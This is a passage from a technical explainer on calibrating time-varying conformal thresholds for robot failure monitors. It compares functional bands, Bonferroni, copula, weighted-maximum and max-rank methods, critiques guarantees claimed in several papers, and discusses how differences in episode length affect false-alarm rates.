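Xu and colleagues' other choice of σ_t makes the band wider at timesteps where successful scores vary more. The user finds each episode's largest absolute deviation from the mean curve in A, and leaves out the episodes whose largest deviation exceeds the (1−α)-quantile. At each timestep, σ_t is the largest absolute deviation among the remaining episodes. Xu and colleagues took this trimmed maximum from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, who showed that, for two-sided bands, it is asymptotically no less efficient than constant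 width.

The trimming keeps one outlier episode from disabling the monitor at some timestep. Suppose A has 20 episodes, and a camera glitch gives one a score of 12 during the approach, where the others score about 1. Without trimming, σ_t for the approach would be over 10, and the monitor would miss even a large rise in the score there. With α = 0.05, the user sets this episode aside and σ_t stays small. The user still computes the mean from all 20 episodes, so the glitch raises it from about 1 to about 1.55.

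With fewer than 19 episodes in A, the formula trims nothing at α = 0.05. The modulation function is then a plain maximum over a handful of episodes, which can cause the opposite problem. If those episodes agree closely at one timestep, σ_t is tiny there and ordinary episodes in B get very large scaled deviations. For example, if σ_t for the lift were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the episode in the table would have a scaled deviation of 6 instead of 1.2. If h rose to 6 as a result, the threshold during placing would rise from 9 to 17.

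Xu and colleagues used the trimmed maximum for all their simulated tasks. On real robots, they used constant modulation for towel folding and for one of the two policies that cleaned up a spill. The mean curve in the real-robot experiments sometimes came from as few as four episodes. A fixed height is safer with so little data because it does not require estimating the spread at every timestep.

The trimmed maximum uses absolute deviations, so a timestep where some successes score far below the mean gets a higher upper threshold. It also depends on α, because α determines how many episodes the user sets aside. A stricter α can therefore change the shape of the band as well as its height, and the 5% threshold need not lie above the 10% threshold at every timestep. σ_t is zero wherever all the remaining episodes have the same score, such as at the first timestep of a running total that starts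 at zero. A small minimum value for σ_t, fixed in advance, prevents division by zero without affecting the guarantee.

### A reversed sign in the published formula

Xu and colleagues print the deviation as (μ_t − s_{j,t})/σ_t, with the mean first, so it is large when a score falls far below the mean. For the episode in the table, the printed formula gives −0.4, −1.2, −1.5 and −0.2. The largest value, −0.2, comes from the release, and the rise to 8 during placing does not affect the result.

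A user who followed the formula literally would measure how far successful scores fall below the mean, then place the threshold that far above it. This would do little harm if scores varied equally in both directions, but failure scores often don't. The squared distance that Xu and colleagues favour, for example, can't go below zero but has no upper limit. With such a score, the threshold would tend to be too low, and the monitor would interrupt more successful episodes than α allows.

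The sign is probably a misprint, because the guarantee that Xu and colleagues state for the upper limit requires the score minus the mean. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) has the terms in the same order as Xu and colleagues' formula in its algorithm. The formula alone doesn't show which sign either group used in its experiments. Römer and colleagues take the absolute value, so the order doesn't affect their result.

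### One band for several tasks

*SAFE* (2025) applies the band to generalist policies. A small network computes a failure score from the policy's internal activations. Unlike the score of Xu and colleagues, this one is learned from failed episodes as well as successful ones, but calibration still uses only successful episodes.

One version of the network produces a number between 0 and 1 at each timestep and adds these up, so the score rises during every episode, including successful ones. A constant threshold would have to exceed the totals that successful episodes reach by the end, whereas the band can start low and rise with the mean curve.

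In the simulated benchmark LIBERO-10, the robot attempts each of ten long tasks 50 times. *SAFE* reserves three tasks for testing and uses 60% of the episodes from the other seven to train the network. That leaves 140 episodes, and the successful ones among them calibrate the band, with the trimmed maximum as modulation. One of the policies, OpenVLA, succeeds in about 54% of its episodes, which would leave around 75 successes, or 11 per task. That is too few for a separate band for each task at α = 0.05, but enough for one shared band. (The same 140 episodes also served to choose the network's settings, which weakens the guarantee.)

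Pooling scores from different tasks can blur the shape of the band. Suppose successful episodes typically have scores of (1, 5, 1, 1) in one task and (1, 1, 5, 1) in another, and both tasks are equally common. The pooled mean is (1, 3, 3, 1). The threshold has to reach about 5 at the second and third timesteps to let ordinary successes through, so a score of 4 at the third timestep raises no alarm, even though it is highly unusual for the first task. A shared band works best when the scores of different tasks follow similar curves.

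The guarantee for a shared band applies to a new successful episode drawn from the same mixture of tasks as the calibration episodes. *SAFE* uses the band on tasks reserved for testing, where that condition may not hold. The share of successful episodes without a false alarm was close to 1 − α in two of five combinations of policy and benchmark, and lower in the other three. *SAFE* attributes the shortfall to differences between the scores on calibration and test tasks, but keeps the band as a principled way to choose a threshold.

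The paper also describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. This phrase is easy to misread because α is not the share of alarms that are false.

### Applying the band to a running maximum

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that an episode will succeed. They use temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Training moves each prediction towards the one at the next timestep, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome. The failure score is one minus the predicted probability, and they calibrate a band for it with the trimmed maximum.

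If a score has a fixed upper limit, the threshold can exceed that limit at some timesteps, and the monitor can't raise an alarm there. For example, if the score can't exceed 1 and at some timestep the mean is 0.4, σ_t is 0.3 and h is 2.5, the threshold is 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor will miss any failure that is visible only at such timesteps.

The paper is inconsistent about which score the monitor compares with the threshold. The main text and pseudocode use the current score. The appendix uses the highest score so far and gives this as the reason the guarantee holds at every timestep. A running maximum isn't necessary for the guarantee, because calibration already takes each episode's largest scaled deviation over all timesteps.

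A band for running maxima is also valid if the user replaces every score with the highest score so far before computing the mean, the modulation function and the deviations. However, this reduces sensitivity after a peak. A typical Square episode with scores (1, 2, 5, 2) has running maxima (1, 2, 5, 5), so the mean curve stays at about 5 during the release. A score of 4 at that point would exceed the original threshold of 3 but leave the running maximum at 5.

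Calibrating on current scores but monitoring running maxima triggers a false alarm on nearly every success. The typical episode has a running maximum of 5 at the release, where the threshold is 3. The reverse is safe, because a current score is never higher than the running maximum.

### How the band differs from separate quantiles

Computing a separate conformal quantile at each timestep also produces a threshold that changes over the episode. This threshold adapts to the shape of each timestep's score distribution without a modulation function, but it gives only pointwise coverage. The thresholds calibrated on the 19 reused episodes above are of this kind.

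The user can keep the shape of these thresholds and still get simultaneous coverage. Let q_t be the quantile at timestep t, computed from A, and set σ_t = q_t − μ_t, provided this is positive at every timestep. With h = 1, the band coincides with the separate quantiles. Calibration on B then determines the h needed for simultaneous coverage. If h is 1.6, each threshold lies 60% further above the mean than the separate quantile.

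The single number h controls the total false alarm rate for the episode, but simultaneous coverage doesn't determine when the false alarms occur. The modulation function affects their timing only indirectly, because two timesteps can have the same σ_t and yet differ in how often scores from successful episodes go far beyond it. If large spikes are common during placing and rare during the lift, most of the false alarms will come during placing, even though the band is wider there.

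## Can each timestep be given its own share of the error budget?

With the Bonferroni method, a standard correction for running many statistical tests at once, the user divides α among the timesteps in advance and calibrates each timestep separately, using its share as the limit on its false-alarm rate. This requires a much larger calibration set than a max-score threshold does. Newer methods need less data or give lower thresholds because they account for the tendency of scores at different timesteps to rise together, but two of these methods have weaker finite-sample guarantees than their papers claim.

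### Dividing α by the number of timesteps

Suppose every episode has T timesteps, and give timestep t the share α_t, so that the shares add up to α. The threshold at timestep t is the conformal quantile of the n calibration scores there, computed with α_t in place of α. A new successful episode exceeds it at that timestep with probability at most α_t. By the union bound,

P(false alarm at any timestep) ≤ α_1 + … + α_T = α.

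The error budget is usually split equally, so each timestep gets α/T and k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α/T)⌉. If n is less than T/α − 1, k exceeds n and the threshold is infinite. For 100 timesteps at α = 0.05, the user needs at least 1,999 successful episodes to get a finite threshold, compared with 19 for the max-score threshold.

| Timesteps | Episodes needed at α = 0.10 | Episodes needed at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
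| 10 | 99 | 199 |
| 19 (Square, eight actions per plan) | 189 | 379 |
| 38 (Square, four actions per plan) | 379 | 759 |
| 100 | 999 | 1,999 |
| any number, max-score threshold | 9 | 19 |

Xu and colleagues used 629 Square episodes to set the width of their band, and that would be enough episodes for 31 timesteps at α = 0.05.

Unequal shares let the user allow more false alarms where failures are most dangerous. A timestep with share α_t needs at least 1/α_t − 1 calibration episodes for a finite threshold, so the smallest nonzero share determines the minimum size of the calibration set. The user can also give some timesteps no share. Giving 1% to each of five timesteps requires only 99 episodes, but the monitor then can't raise an alarm at any other timestep.

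A compromise that needs fewer calibration episodes is to divide α among stages of the task. In the Square task, the user could calibrate a separate max-score threshold for the approach, the lift, the placing and the release, each at 1.25%. This takes 79 successful episodes, however many timesteps each stage contains. If the same rule marks the stages in every episode, each stage causes false alarms in at most 1.25% of successful episodes.

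### Why correlated scores make the thresholds too high

With 1,999 calibration episodes and 100 timesteps, the threshold at each timestep is the highest calibration score at that timestep. A new successful episode therefore raises a false alarm exactly when it has the highest score of all 2,000 episodes at one or more timesteps. If a different episode has the highest score at each timestep, 100 episodes have the highest score at some timestep, and the new episode is one of them with probability 100/2,000, or 5%.

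When scores change slowly, one episode may have the highest score for many timesteps in a row. If only ten different episodes have the highest score at some point, on average, the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. The user was willing to accept 5%, so the thresholds are higher than necessary and the monitor misses failures it could have caught. The rate would be 4.9% if the timesteps were independent, so nearly all of the gap between 0.5% and 5% comes from correlation between timesteps.

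In *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) applied the Bonferroni method to forecasts of several future values. Their recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, predicts all the future values at once. The calibration score at each step is the absolute error of the forecast, and the threshold on that error sets the width of an interval around the prediction. They wanted the intervals to contain the whole future sequence with 90% probability.

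| Forecast | Steps | Whole sequence covered, each step at 90% | Whole sequence covered, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Brain signals (EEG) | 10 | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 55.5% | 89.7% |

On the EEG data, the uncorrected intervals covered only 59.4% of whole sequences, though this was more than the 35% expected from ten independent steps at 90% each. With the correction, the error rate fell to 3.5%, about a third of what the target allowed, but the intervals averaged 62 units wide. A network that learned its intervals directly produced intervals 21 units wide, but they covered the whole sequence only 48% of the time.

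The theorem does not cover the COVID-19 result. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues had 100 calibration sequences for 50 steps, but their rule needs 499 at α = 0.10. By their formula, every interval should have been infinitely wide, yet the paper reports an average width of 734. The experiment must have substituted a finite value, perhaps the largest calibration error.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues also require the network to predict all steps at once, and *EMForecaster* (2025), which applies the same Bonferroni correction to wireless networks, repeats this condition. The correction doesn't need this condition because, as *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes, it assumes nothing about how the steps depend on each other. A monitor can therefore use the correction even if each score is computed partly from earlier ones.

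### What a copula describes

To do better than Bonferroni, the user has to measure how often high scores at different timesteps fall in the same episode. Ranks are easier to compare across timesteps than raw scores, because a score of 5 may be normal during placing and extreme during the lift. Let F_t(s) be the share of successful episodes that score at most s at timestep t, and let U_t = F_t(s_t), where s_t is the episode's score at that timestep. If U_t = 0.98, the episode scores at least as high at timestep t as 98% of successful episodes. If the scores have a continuous distribution, U_t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across successful episodes at every timestep.

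A copula is the joint distribution of these ranks:

C(u_1, …, u_T) = P(U_1 ≤ u_1, …, U_T ≤ u_T).

The copula C fully describes the dependence between timesteps, but not the size of the scores. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever U_t exceeds u_t, then C(u_1, …, u_T) is the probability that a successful episode has no false alarm. Setting the thresholds means finding levels u_t for which this probability is at least 1 − α, then converting each level back into a score.

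For 20 timesteps and α = 0.05, the equal levels that achieve this depend on the copula:

| Dependence between timesteps | Level at each timestep | Error share at each timestep | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rank at every timestep | 0.95 | 5% | 100% |
| Independent | 0.9974 | 0.26% | 5.1% |
| Never two exceedances in one episode | 0.9975 | 0.25% | 5% |

The last row is the worst case and matches Bonferroni. Each timestep can have a larger share when the positive dependence is stronger.

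### Copula conformal prediction and its guarantee

Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, estimate the copula from data. Their method, CopulaCPTS, uses two calibration sets, which we again call A and B. It was built for forecast errors, but the steps are the same for failure scores:

1. At each timestep, use the scores in A to estimate F_t.
2. Convert every episode in B into T estimated ranks.
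3. Search for levels u_1 to u_T such that the number of episodes in B that stay below them at every timestep, divided by n_B + 1, is at least 1 − α. Among all such levels, choose those with the smallest sum.
4. Use A again to convert each level into a threshold.

Minimising the sum of the levels is the same as maximising the sum of the error shares 1 − u_t. Bonferroni limits that sum to α, while CopulaCPTS lets it grow as far as the episodes in B allow. Sun and Yu search for the levels by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the condition, adjusting the levels in small steps.

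They claim to prove simultaneous coverage of at least 1 − α in finite samples. The proof treats the new sequence's ranks as if they had a single position among those in B, with every position equally likely. But an episode can rank higher than another at one timestep and lower at the next, so lists of T ranks have no single order. The search also fits T separate levels to B, which makes the episodes in B more likely than a new one to stay below those levels.

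A small example shows that the claim can fail. Suppose A is very large, B contains 19 episodes and α = 0.05. The condition in step 3 then requires all 19 episodes to stay below the levels, and the search picks the highest rank in B at each timestep. A new episode has a 19/20 chance of staying below each level. With 20 independent timesteps, its chance of staying below all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, instead of the claimed 95%.

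The argument does work if all timesteps share one level. Each episode in B then contributes a single number, its highest rank over all timesteps, and the conformal quantile of these numbers is a valid shared level. This is a max-score threshold applied to ranks. Sharing a level seems to lose little. Sun and Yu compared shared and separate levels on five datasets and found no significant difference in coverage or region size. To keep separate levels, the user could treat them as the shape of a threshold and set its height using a third group of episodes.

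Even with a shared level, A has to be fairly large. All scores above the highest one in A at a given timestep get the same rank, so the threshold becomes infinite if too many successes exceed A's highest score at some timestep. With 20 independent timesteps, A needs about 390 episodes before 95% of new successes stay within its range throughout, nearly as many as the 399 that Bonferroni requires. Strong correlation between timesteps reduces the number considerably.

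### Optimised weights for the highest score

Weights avoid this problem because a threshold of the form "constant divided by weight" can be higher than any score in A. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed weights for trajectory forecasts in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*. They considered the Bonferroni correction, which earlier work on safe planning and runtime verification had used, too conservative to be practical.

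Their method multiplies the score at each timestep by a weight w_t before taking the maximum. With failure scores in place of forecast errors, the weights come from the n_A episodes in A and solve this problem:

minimise the (1 − α)-quantile of R_1, …, R_{n_A},

where R_i = max over t of w_t s_{i,t}, all w_t ≥ 0, and w_1 + … + w_T = 1.

Without the last condition, the user could make the quantile zero by setting every weight to zero. The user then uses set B to set the height of the threshold curve, taking the conformal quantile C of the weighted maxima in B and using C/w_t as the threshold at timestep t.

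This is a functional band with zero mean, so its false-alarm rate is at most α. Setting μ_t = 0 and σ_t = 1/w_t turns the largest scaled deviation into the weighted maximum, and the band's threshold hσ_t into C/w_t. The optimisation is therefore another way to choose the modulation function.

The resulting modulation is close to the trimmed maximum of the previous section. The quantile excludes a fraction α of the episodes in A. Once those episodes are chosen, the best weights are inversely proportional to M_t, the highest remaining score at timestep t, and the quantile equals 1/(1/M_1 + … + 1/M_T). The program chooses which episodes to exclude to minimize this value.

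That criterion favours timesteps where scores are already low. Suppose A has 20 episodes and α = 0.05, so the program can ignore one. Scores normally reach 1 during the approach and 8 during placing, but one episode scores 4 during the approach and another scores 20 during placing. Considering only these two timesteps, the options are:

| Ignored episode | M during approach | M during placing | Quantile |
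|---|---|---|---|
| The one that scores 4 during the approach | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| The one that scores 20 during placing | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |

The program chooses the first option. Its thresholds work very well during the approach, but a failure that scores 15 during placing probably raises no alarm. A contains only successes, so the problem includes no information about when failures tend to happen.

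Scores of zero cause a more basic problem. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that all the weights are positive if all the forecast errors are. A running total that starts at zero in every episode breaks this condition. The program can then put all the weight on the first timestep, reach a quantile of zero and leave the other timesteps without a threshold. Leaving out the first timestep, or adding a small fixed constant to every score, would prevent this.

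Cleaveland and colleagues first encode each maximum in the optimization problem with yes-or-no variables that mark the timestep where it occurs, then prove that dropping these variables does not change the optimal quantile. With 50 trajectories of 20 steps, the simplified program took 0.2 seconds to solve on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for the original.

### Taking the maximum of the ranks

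Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, use ranks without splitting the calibration set. They rank the n calibration episodes separately at each timestep, keep each episode's highest rank, and take the conformal quantile r of these highest ranks. The threshold at each timestep is the r-th smallest score there. A timestep with large scores can't dominate, as it can with the plain maximum. (Statisticians know the plain maximum as the max-T method of Westfall and Young, from 1993. Timans and colleagues point out that conformal researchers had been using it without recognising it.)

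With 39 episodes and α = 0.05, r is the 38th smallest of the episodes' highest ranks. If the episodes rank in the same order at every timestep, r is 38 and each threshold is the second-highest score at its timestep. If different episodes have the highest score at different timesteps, at least two have a highest rank of 39, so r is 39 and each threshold is the highest score at its timestep.

In small samples, max-rank also falls short of the valid coverage that Timans and colleagues claim for it under the usual conformal assumptions. This is because it ranks the calibration episodes only among themselves, without the new episode. With 39 calibration episodes and 20 independent timesteps, the threshold at each timestep is almost always the highest calibration score there, and about 40% of new successful episodes exceed at least one threshold. With 19 episodes the figure is 64%, as with the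 reused episodes in the previous section.

Timans and colleagues' derivation treats the calibration scores at each timestep as a good estimate of the true distribution, which is reasonable only for large n. In their simulations, uncorrelated tests required roughly 100 calibration samples per test to keep the error rate at 5%. For 20 timesteps, that would be 2,000 episodes, about five times as many as Bonferroni needs for a finite threshold. They acknowledge that the method needs enough samples for the number of tests, and that correlation lowers the requirement. Computing the ranks from A and calibrating their maximum on B would restore the exact guarantee, and leads to the shared-level version of CopulaCPTS.

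Bonferroni is wasteful under positive correlation but remains valid, even with few episodes. Timans and colleagues, like Sun and Yu, nevertheless describe it as assuming independence. When the calibration set is small, Bonferroni protects the user by giving an infinite threshold, whereas max-rank gives a finite one that is too low.

### How much narrower the limits became

All three groups compared their method with Bonferroni. In the table, coverage means that the whole sequence, or every output at once, stayed within its limits.

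| Data | Steps or outputs | Target | Bonferroni coverage | New method | Its coverage | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, noisier version | 25 | 90% | 94.5% | Sun and Yu | 90.6% | 9% (area) |
| Simulated drone | 10 | 90% | 91.6% | Sun and Yu | 90.0% | 47% (volume) |
| COVID-19 cases | 50 | 90% | 95.4% | Sun and Yu | 90.5% | 33% (width) |
| Vehicles in traffic | 30 | 90% | 98.8% | Sun and Yu | 90.2% | 68% (area) |
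| Simulated pedestrians | 20 | 95% | 99.5% | Cleaveland and colleagues | 95.6% | plotted only |
| F16 altitude | 25 | 95% | 99.3% | Cleaveland and colleagues | 95.3% | plotted only |
| River flows | 8 | 90% | 92% | Timans and colleagues | 90% | 15% (width) |
| Product prices | 16 | 90% | 96% | Timans and colleagues | 90% | 29% (width) |

The new methods came close to their targets, but most of these experiments had far more calibration data than robot monitors usually do. Sun and Yu had 2,250 calibration sequences for the particles and for the drone, and split them evenly between A and B. Timans and colleagues had over 1,800 samples for each of the two datasets in the table. Errors like those in the small examples above would be hard to see at that scale. The COVID-19 experiment had only 100 calibration sequences, and there CopulaCPTS fell below its target in one of three runs, which Sun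 and Yu attribute to the scarcity of data.

Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 of their 646 pedestrian trajectories for the weights and the other 596 for the height, and repeated the random split 100 times. For the F16, they had 1,000 trajectories and tried using 100, 200 and 400 of them for the weights. Putting more trajectories in A made the regions slightly smaller, but it left fewer for B, so coverage varied more between splits. Average coverage was 95.3% for all three sizes of A.

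The reductions in area are harder to apply to alarms. A threshold on a failure score corresponds to the radius of a region, so a 68% smaller area would mean a threshold only about 43% lower. The published areas also vary within one paper. In Sun and Yu's main results for the less noisy particle data, the average area is 1.97 for Bonferroni and 1.08 for their own method. Their appendix gives 1.2 for Bonferroni with the same kind of forecaster and lists 1.97 under a different network. If 1.2 is correct, the reduction is 10% instead of 45%.

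Cleaveland and colleagues found a larger improvement for pedestrians than for the F16, and suspect this is because the pedestrian errors had longer tails. With 20 steps and a 5% target, Bonferroni uses the 99.75th percentile at each step, which is far above the 95th when the tail is long. Avoiding Bonferroni should likewise help most with failure scores that have occasional extreme spikes.

A monitor that already uses a max-score threshold has less to gain from ranks or weights. Only Timans and colleagues included the plain maximum in their comparison. Their max-rank intervals were 10% narrower than plain-maximum intervals for the river flows and 3% narrower for the product prices. On a third dataset, of website traffic, they were 40% narrower, and the plain maximum did worse than Bonferroni. They note that the plain maximum depends on the outputs having comparable scales, which probably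 explains much of the difference. Ranks or weights should therefore help a robot monitor most if its normal scores differ greatly between stages of the task.

None of these experiments involved failure alarms. Sun and Yu, like Cleaveland and colleagues, tested their method on forecasts, mostly of trajectories. Timans and colleagues tested theirs on regression and on locating objects in images, and left time series to future work. The false-alarm guarantees still apply to failure alarms wherever the calibration is valid, because they hold for any score. But the experiments don't show how many more failures the lower thresholds would catch, or how much sooner, because that depends on the scores of failed episodes, which they did not include.

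## What happens when episodes differ in length or speed?

A time-varying band has one threshold per timestep, and the construction above assumed that every successful episode has a score at every timestep. But successful episodes end when the task is done, so their lengths differ. On the Square task, with a new plan every eight control steps, a success two standard deviations faster than average yields 14 scores, and one two standard deviations slower yields 24. The user has to decide how to account for the faster episode when setting the threshold at timestep 20, and what the monitor should do when a new episode runs longer than every calibration episode.

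*SAFE* tests episodes of both fixed and varying length. The LIBERO simulator stops an episode when the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so all failures have the maximum length and successes are shorter. On the real robot, all attempts at a given task last equally long, whether or not they succeed. But the length differs between tasks, from 200 steps for closing a drawer to 500 for unfolding a cloth, so a band shared by both has no drawer scores after step 200. *SAFE* defines its band with a single length T, and this definition does not specify how to include shorter episodes.

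### One rule for every episode

The rank argument doesn't require episodes of equal length. The scores of episode j and its length L_j form one record, and if the episodes are exchangeable, so are the records. Before looking at set B, the user fixes a function that turns any record into one number D_j, then applies it to every episode. The rank argument then applies to these numbers, and the false-alarm rate is at most α if every alarm during a success implies that the episode's own D exceeds h, the conformal quantile of these numbers.

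The simplest such function takes the largest scaled deviation over the timesteps that exist:

D_j = max over t ≤ L_j of (s_{j,t} − μ_t)/σ_t.

A missing score contributes nothing, which is right because a finished episode can't raise an alarm.

The guarantee can fail if the rule depends on B. For example, if the user pads every episode to the length of the longest one in B, each deviation in B depends on the other episodes there, but the new episode doesn't affect that length. Taking the length from A or fixing it in advance avoids this problem. If the user discards successes that are too short to fill the band, the guarantee covers only new successes that are long enough to pass the same test.

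| Rule | Can it run during the episode? | Does it preserve exchangeability? | After the longest calibration episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the timesteps that exist | yes | yes | the user must extend the curve |
| Pad with the last score | yes | yes, with a fixed final length | thresholds continue to that length |
| Truncate at a fixed timestep | yes | yes | monitoring has already stopped |
| Stretch to normalised time | no, it needs the final length | yes, for finished episodes | any finished episode fits |
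| Index by estimated progress | yes | yes, with an estimator trained on other data | thresholds remain defined |

### Padding and truncation

Padding repeats an episode's last score until the episode reaches the longest permitted length, H. In set A, this gives every timestep a mean and a modulation value. In set B, padding is unnecessary and can make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a successful episode ends with a score of 2, and the mean later falls to 1 with a modulation of 0.5. The padded score then has a scaled deviation of (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2 after the robot has finished. This can raise h, and therefore the thresholds, without preventing any false alarms while the robot is running.

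The alternative for set A is to average only the episodes still running at each timestep. The late part of the curve is then based on few episodes. If Square lengths are normally distributed, only about five of 100 successes are still running at timestep 24. Those five are also the slowest, so their scores may not be typical of the rest.

Truncation avoids sparse data by ignoring everything after a fixed timestep. The false-alarm limit holds, but the monitor can't catch later failures. The shortest of 100 Square successes would last roughly 101 control steps, or 13 timesteps. Truncating there would leave the last third of an average episode unmonitored, probably including the release of the nut.

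### A fast and a slow success

Filling the gaps in shorter episodes doesn't align the stages of the task. In this invented example, a fast success spends one timestep on each of the four stages (approach, lift, placing and release), and a slow success spends two. Both score 5 during placing. The means use padding, except in the last row.

| Timestep | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
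| Fast success | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Slow success | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean, half of successes slow | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean, 5% slow | 1 | 1.95 | 4.85 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean, 5% slow, running episodes only | 1 | 1.95 | 4.85 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

When half of the successes are slow, the mean has two low humps instead of the peak of 5 that occurs in every episode. With constant modulation of 1, both kinds of success deviate from the mean by up to 1.5, so h is 1.5 and neither triggers an alarm. But the threshold at timestep 3 is now 5. If the nut slips during the lift of a slow episode and the score rises to 4.5, the monitor misses the slip, even though the normal score at that stage is 2.

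Now suppose that only 5% of successes are slow, α is 0.10, and ordinary variation among the fast ones makes h equal to 1. The padded mean gives a threshold of 3.15 at timestep 5, where the slow success scores 5, so every slow success causes a false alarm. These alarms affect 5% of all successes. This is within the guarantee's 10% limit, which applies to the average over fast and slow episodes. The guarantee would not hold if the policy slowed down after calibration, as it did when Xu and colleagues raised the camera.

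Averaging only the episodes still running gives a mean of 5 at timestep 5, so the slow success raises no alarm. This works only if A contains slow episodes, and with 20 episodes in A, there is a 36% chance that none is slow. In that case the curve ends at timestep 4, and slow successes raise false alarms again if the user carries the last threshold of 3 forward.

### Why long successes look worse

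Accumulated scores add a separate problem, because they grow with time even when nothing is wrong, so a constant threshold can flag a successful episode just for being long. Suppose every timestep of every success scores 0.3. A 14-timestep success then totals 4.2 and a 24-timestep success totals 7.2. If the threshold is 7, the longer one causes a false alarm at its last timestep, even though none of its scores was unusual.

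A band on the running total doesn't necessarily remove this effect. If half of the successes last 14 timesteps and half last 24, padding holds the short ones' totals at 4.2. The mean at timestep 24 is then 5.7, and the long successes lie 1.5 above it only because they took longer. If the mean includes only episodes that are still running, it is 7.2 and the difference disappears.

In two successful real-robot examples from *SAFE*, which uses fixed-length attempts, the accumulated score stopped rising once the robot had completed the task. Time after completion therefore didn't count against the robot, but a robot that takes longer to complete the task may still accumulate a higher score.

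Even if scores don't accumulate, a longer episode has more chances to cross a threshold. Suppose each timestep independently has a 0.27% chance of crossing it, which gave a 5% false-alarm rate over 19 timesteps. The rate is then 3.7% for a successful episode of 14 timesteps and 6.3% for one of 24. The max-score threshold controls the average false-alarm rate across this mix of lengths, but not the rate at each length.

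### Rejecting the clock altogether

Some groups have avoided clock-based bands because of these differences. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitor generalist policies with two scores, each with a constant conformal threshold. One score measures how unusual the policy's internal features are, and the other measures how much its successive plans disagree. They say a time-dependent threshold is "not applicable" when episode lengths vary significantly, as in their real-robot drawer task.

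This is too strong as a claim about validity, because the rule for existing timesteps gives a valid band for episodes of any length up to H. But it is reasonable practical advice. In a long task with several stages, the same timestep can belong to different stages in different episodes, and the band's late thresholds may depend on a few slow successes. A constant threshold doesn't require alignment or a mean curve. Lee and Har chose one for a similar reason.

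Seligmann and colleagues' main real-robot comparison didn't test this choice, because its reported measures don't depend on any particular threshold. It therefore can't show how much a time-varying threshold would have lost on the drawer task.

### Normalised time needs the final length

Dividing each timestep by the episode's final length puts every finished episode on a scale from 0% to 100%. In the example above, fast and slow successes would line up exactly, with placing occurring between 50% and 75%. But the final length is unknown until the episode ends. At timestep 5, an episode that will last 14 timesteps is 36% complete, while one that will last 50 is 10% complete.

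Dividing by the longest permitted length H instead doesn't solve this. Doing so for every episode only changes the units of clock time. Dividing by the final length in calibration but by H at runtime misaligns the stages. Suppose H is 50 and a successful episode takes 20 timesteps. At timestep 12, the robot is placing the nut and scores 5, but 12/50 is 24%, which falls in the approach on the calibrated scale. The band in the earlier table has a threshold of 2 for the approach and 9 for placing, so this ordinary success causes a false alarm.

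A valid online version would raise an alarm only if the score exceeded the threshold for every final length still possible. The true length is one of these, so any alarm would mean the score had exceeded the band at the correct position. The threshold at timestep t would be the highest value of the band between t/H and 1. In this example, it would stay at 9 until timestep 37, after a 20-timestep success had ended, so for most episodes the band would be no better than a constant threshold of 9.

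*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its threshold on normalised time. Its monitor measures how varied a policy's actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions relate to changes in what the robot observes. Small recurrent networks turn these measures into a failure probability. To set the threshold, the method stretches the scores of successful episodes onto a common time grid from 0 to 1 and takes a corrected (1−α)-quantile at each grid point.

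Although they describe this as functional conformal prediction, separate quantiles give only pointwise coverage. They also calibrate on successful episodes used to train the networks, so they treat α as a setting to adjust rather than an exact guarantee. The monitor interrupted 9% of successful episodes at α = 0.01, 26% at 0.05 and 42% at 0.10. Both the pointwise thresholds and the reused episodes would tend to push these rates above α, and the results don't separate the two effects.

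Yang and colleagues define the alarm as the first time the score exceeds the threshold, but they don't specify how to place a running episode on the grid. Recorded episodes have a known final length, so an evaluation can place them exactly. While a robot is still running, the final length is unknown, so the monitor needs one of the substitutes above, and a user would have to recalibrate with that substitute.

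Using an episode's known length in an evaluation can also reveal its outcome. Suppose successes last at most 24 timesteps, failures always run to 50, and the failure score is the number of timesteps elapsed. At 10% of its own length, a success scores at most 2.4 and a failure scores 5. The normalised threshold would flag every failure within the first tenth of the episode. No live monitor could do this, because at timestep 5 every success also scores 5. A recurrent network trained on data where failures run longer could learn to count timesteps, though this example doesn't show that *Tri-Info* gets its early alarms this way.

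*Tri-Info* and *SAFE* also guard against differences in episode length when they measure how well scores separate failures from successes. *Tri-Info* cuts all episodes to the length of the shortest success before taking the highest score, and *SAFE* uses the shortest length for each task. *SAFE* explains that, without this cut, a score that only counted time would separate failures from successes perfectly on LIBERO. These cuts make the comparison fairer, but they don't determine where a live episode belongs on a normalised grid.

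### What curve registration can prove

Stretching an episode evenly still leaves its stages misaligned if the robot is slow only during placing. Statisticians distinguish differences in the height of curves (amplitude) from differences in the timing of their features (phase). Registration removes phase differences by stretching some parts of a curve's time axis and compressing others until its features line up with those of a template. This uses a warping function, which always increases and matches the curve's start and end to those of the template.

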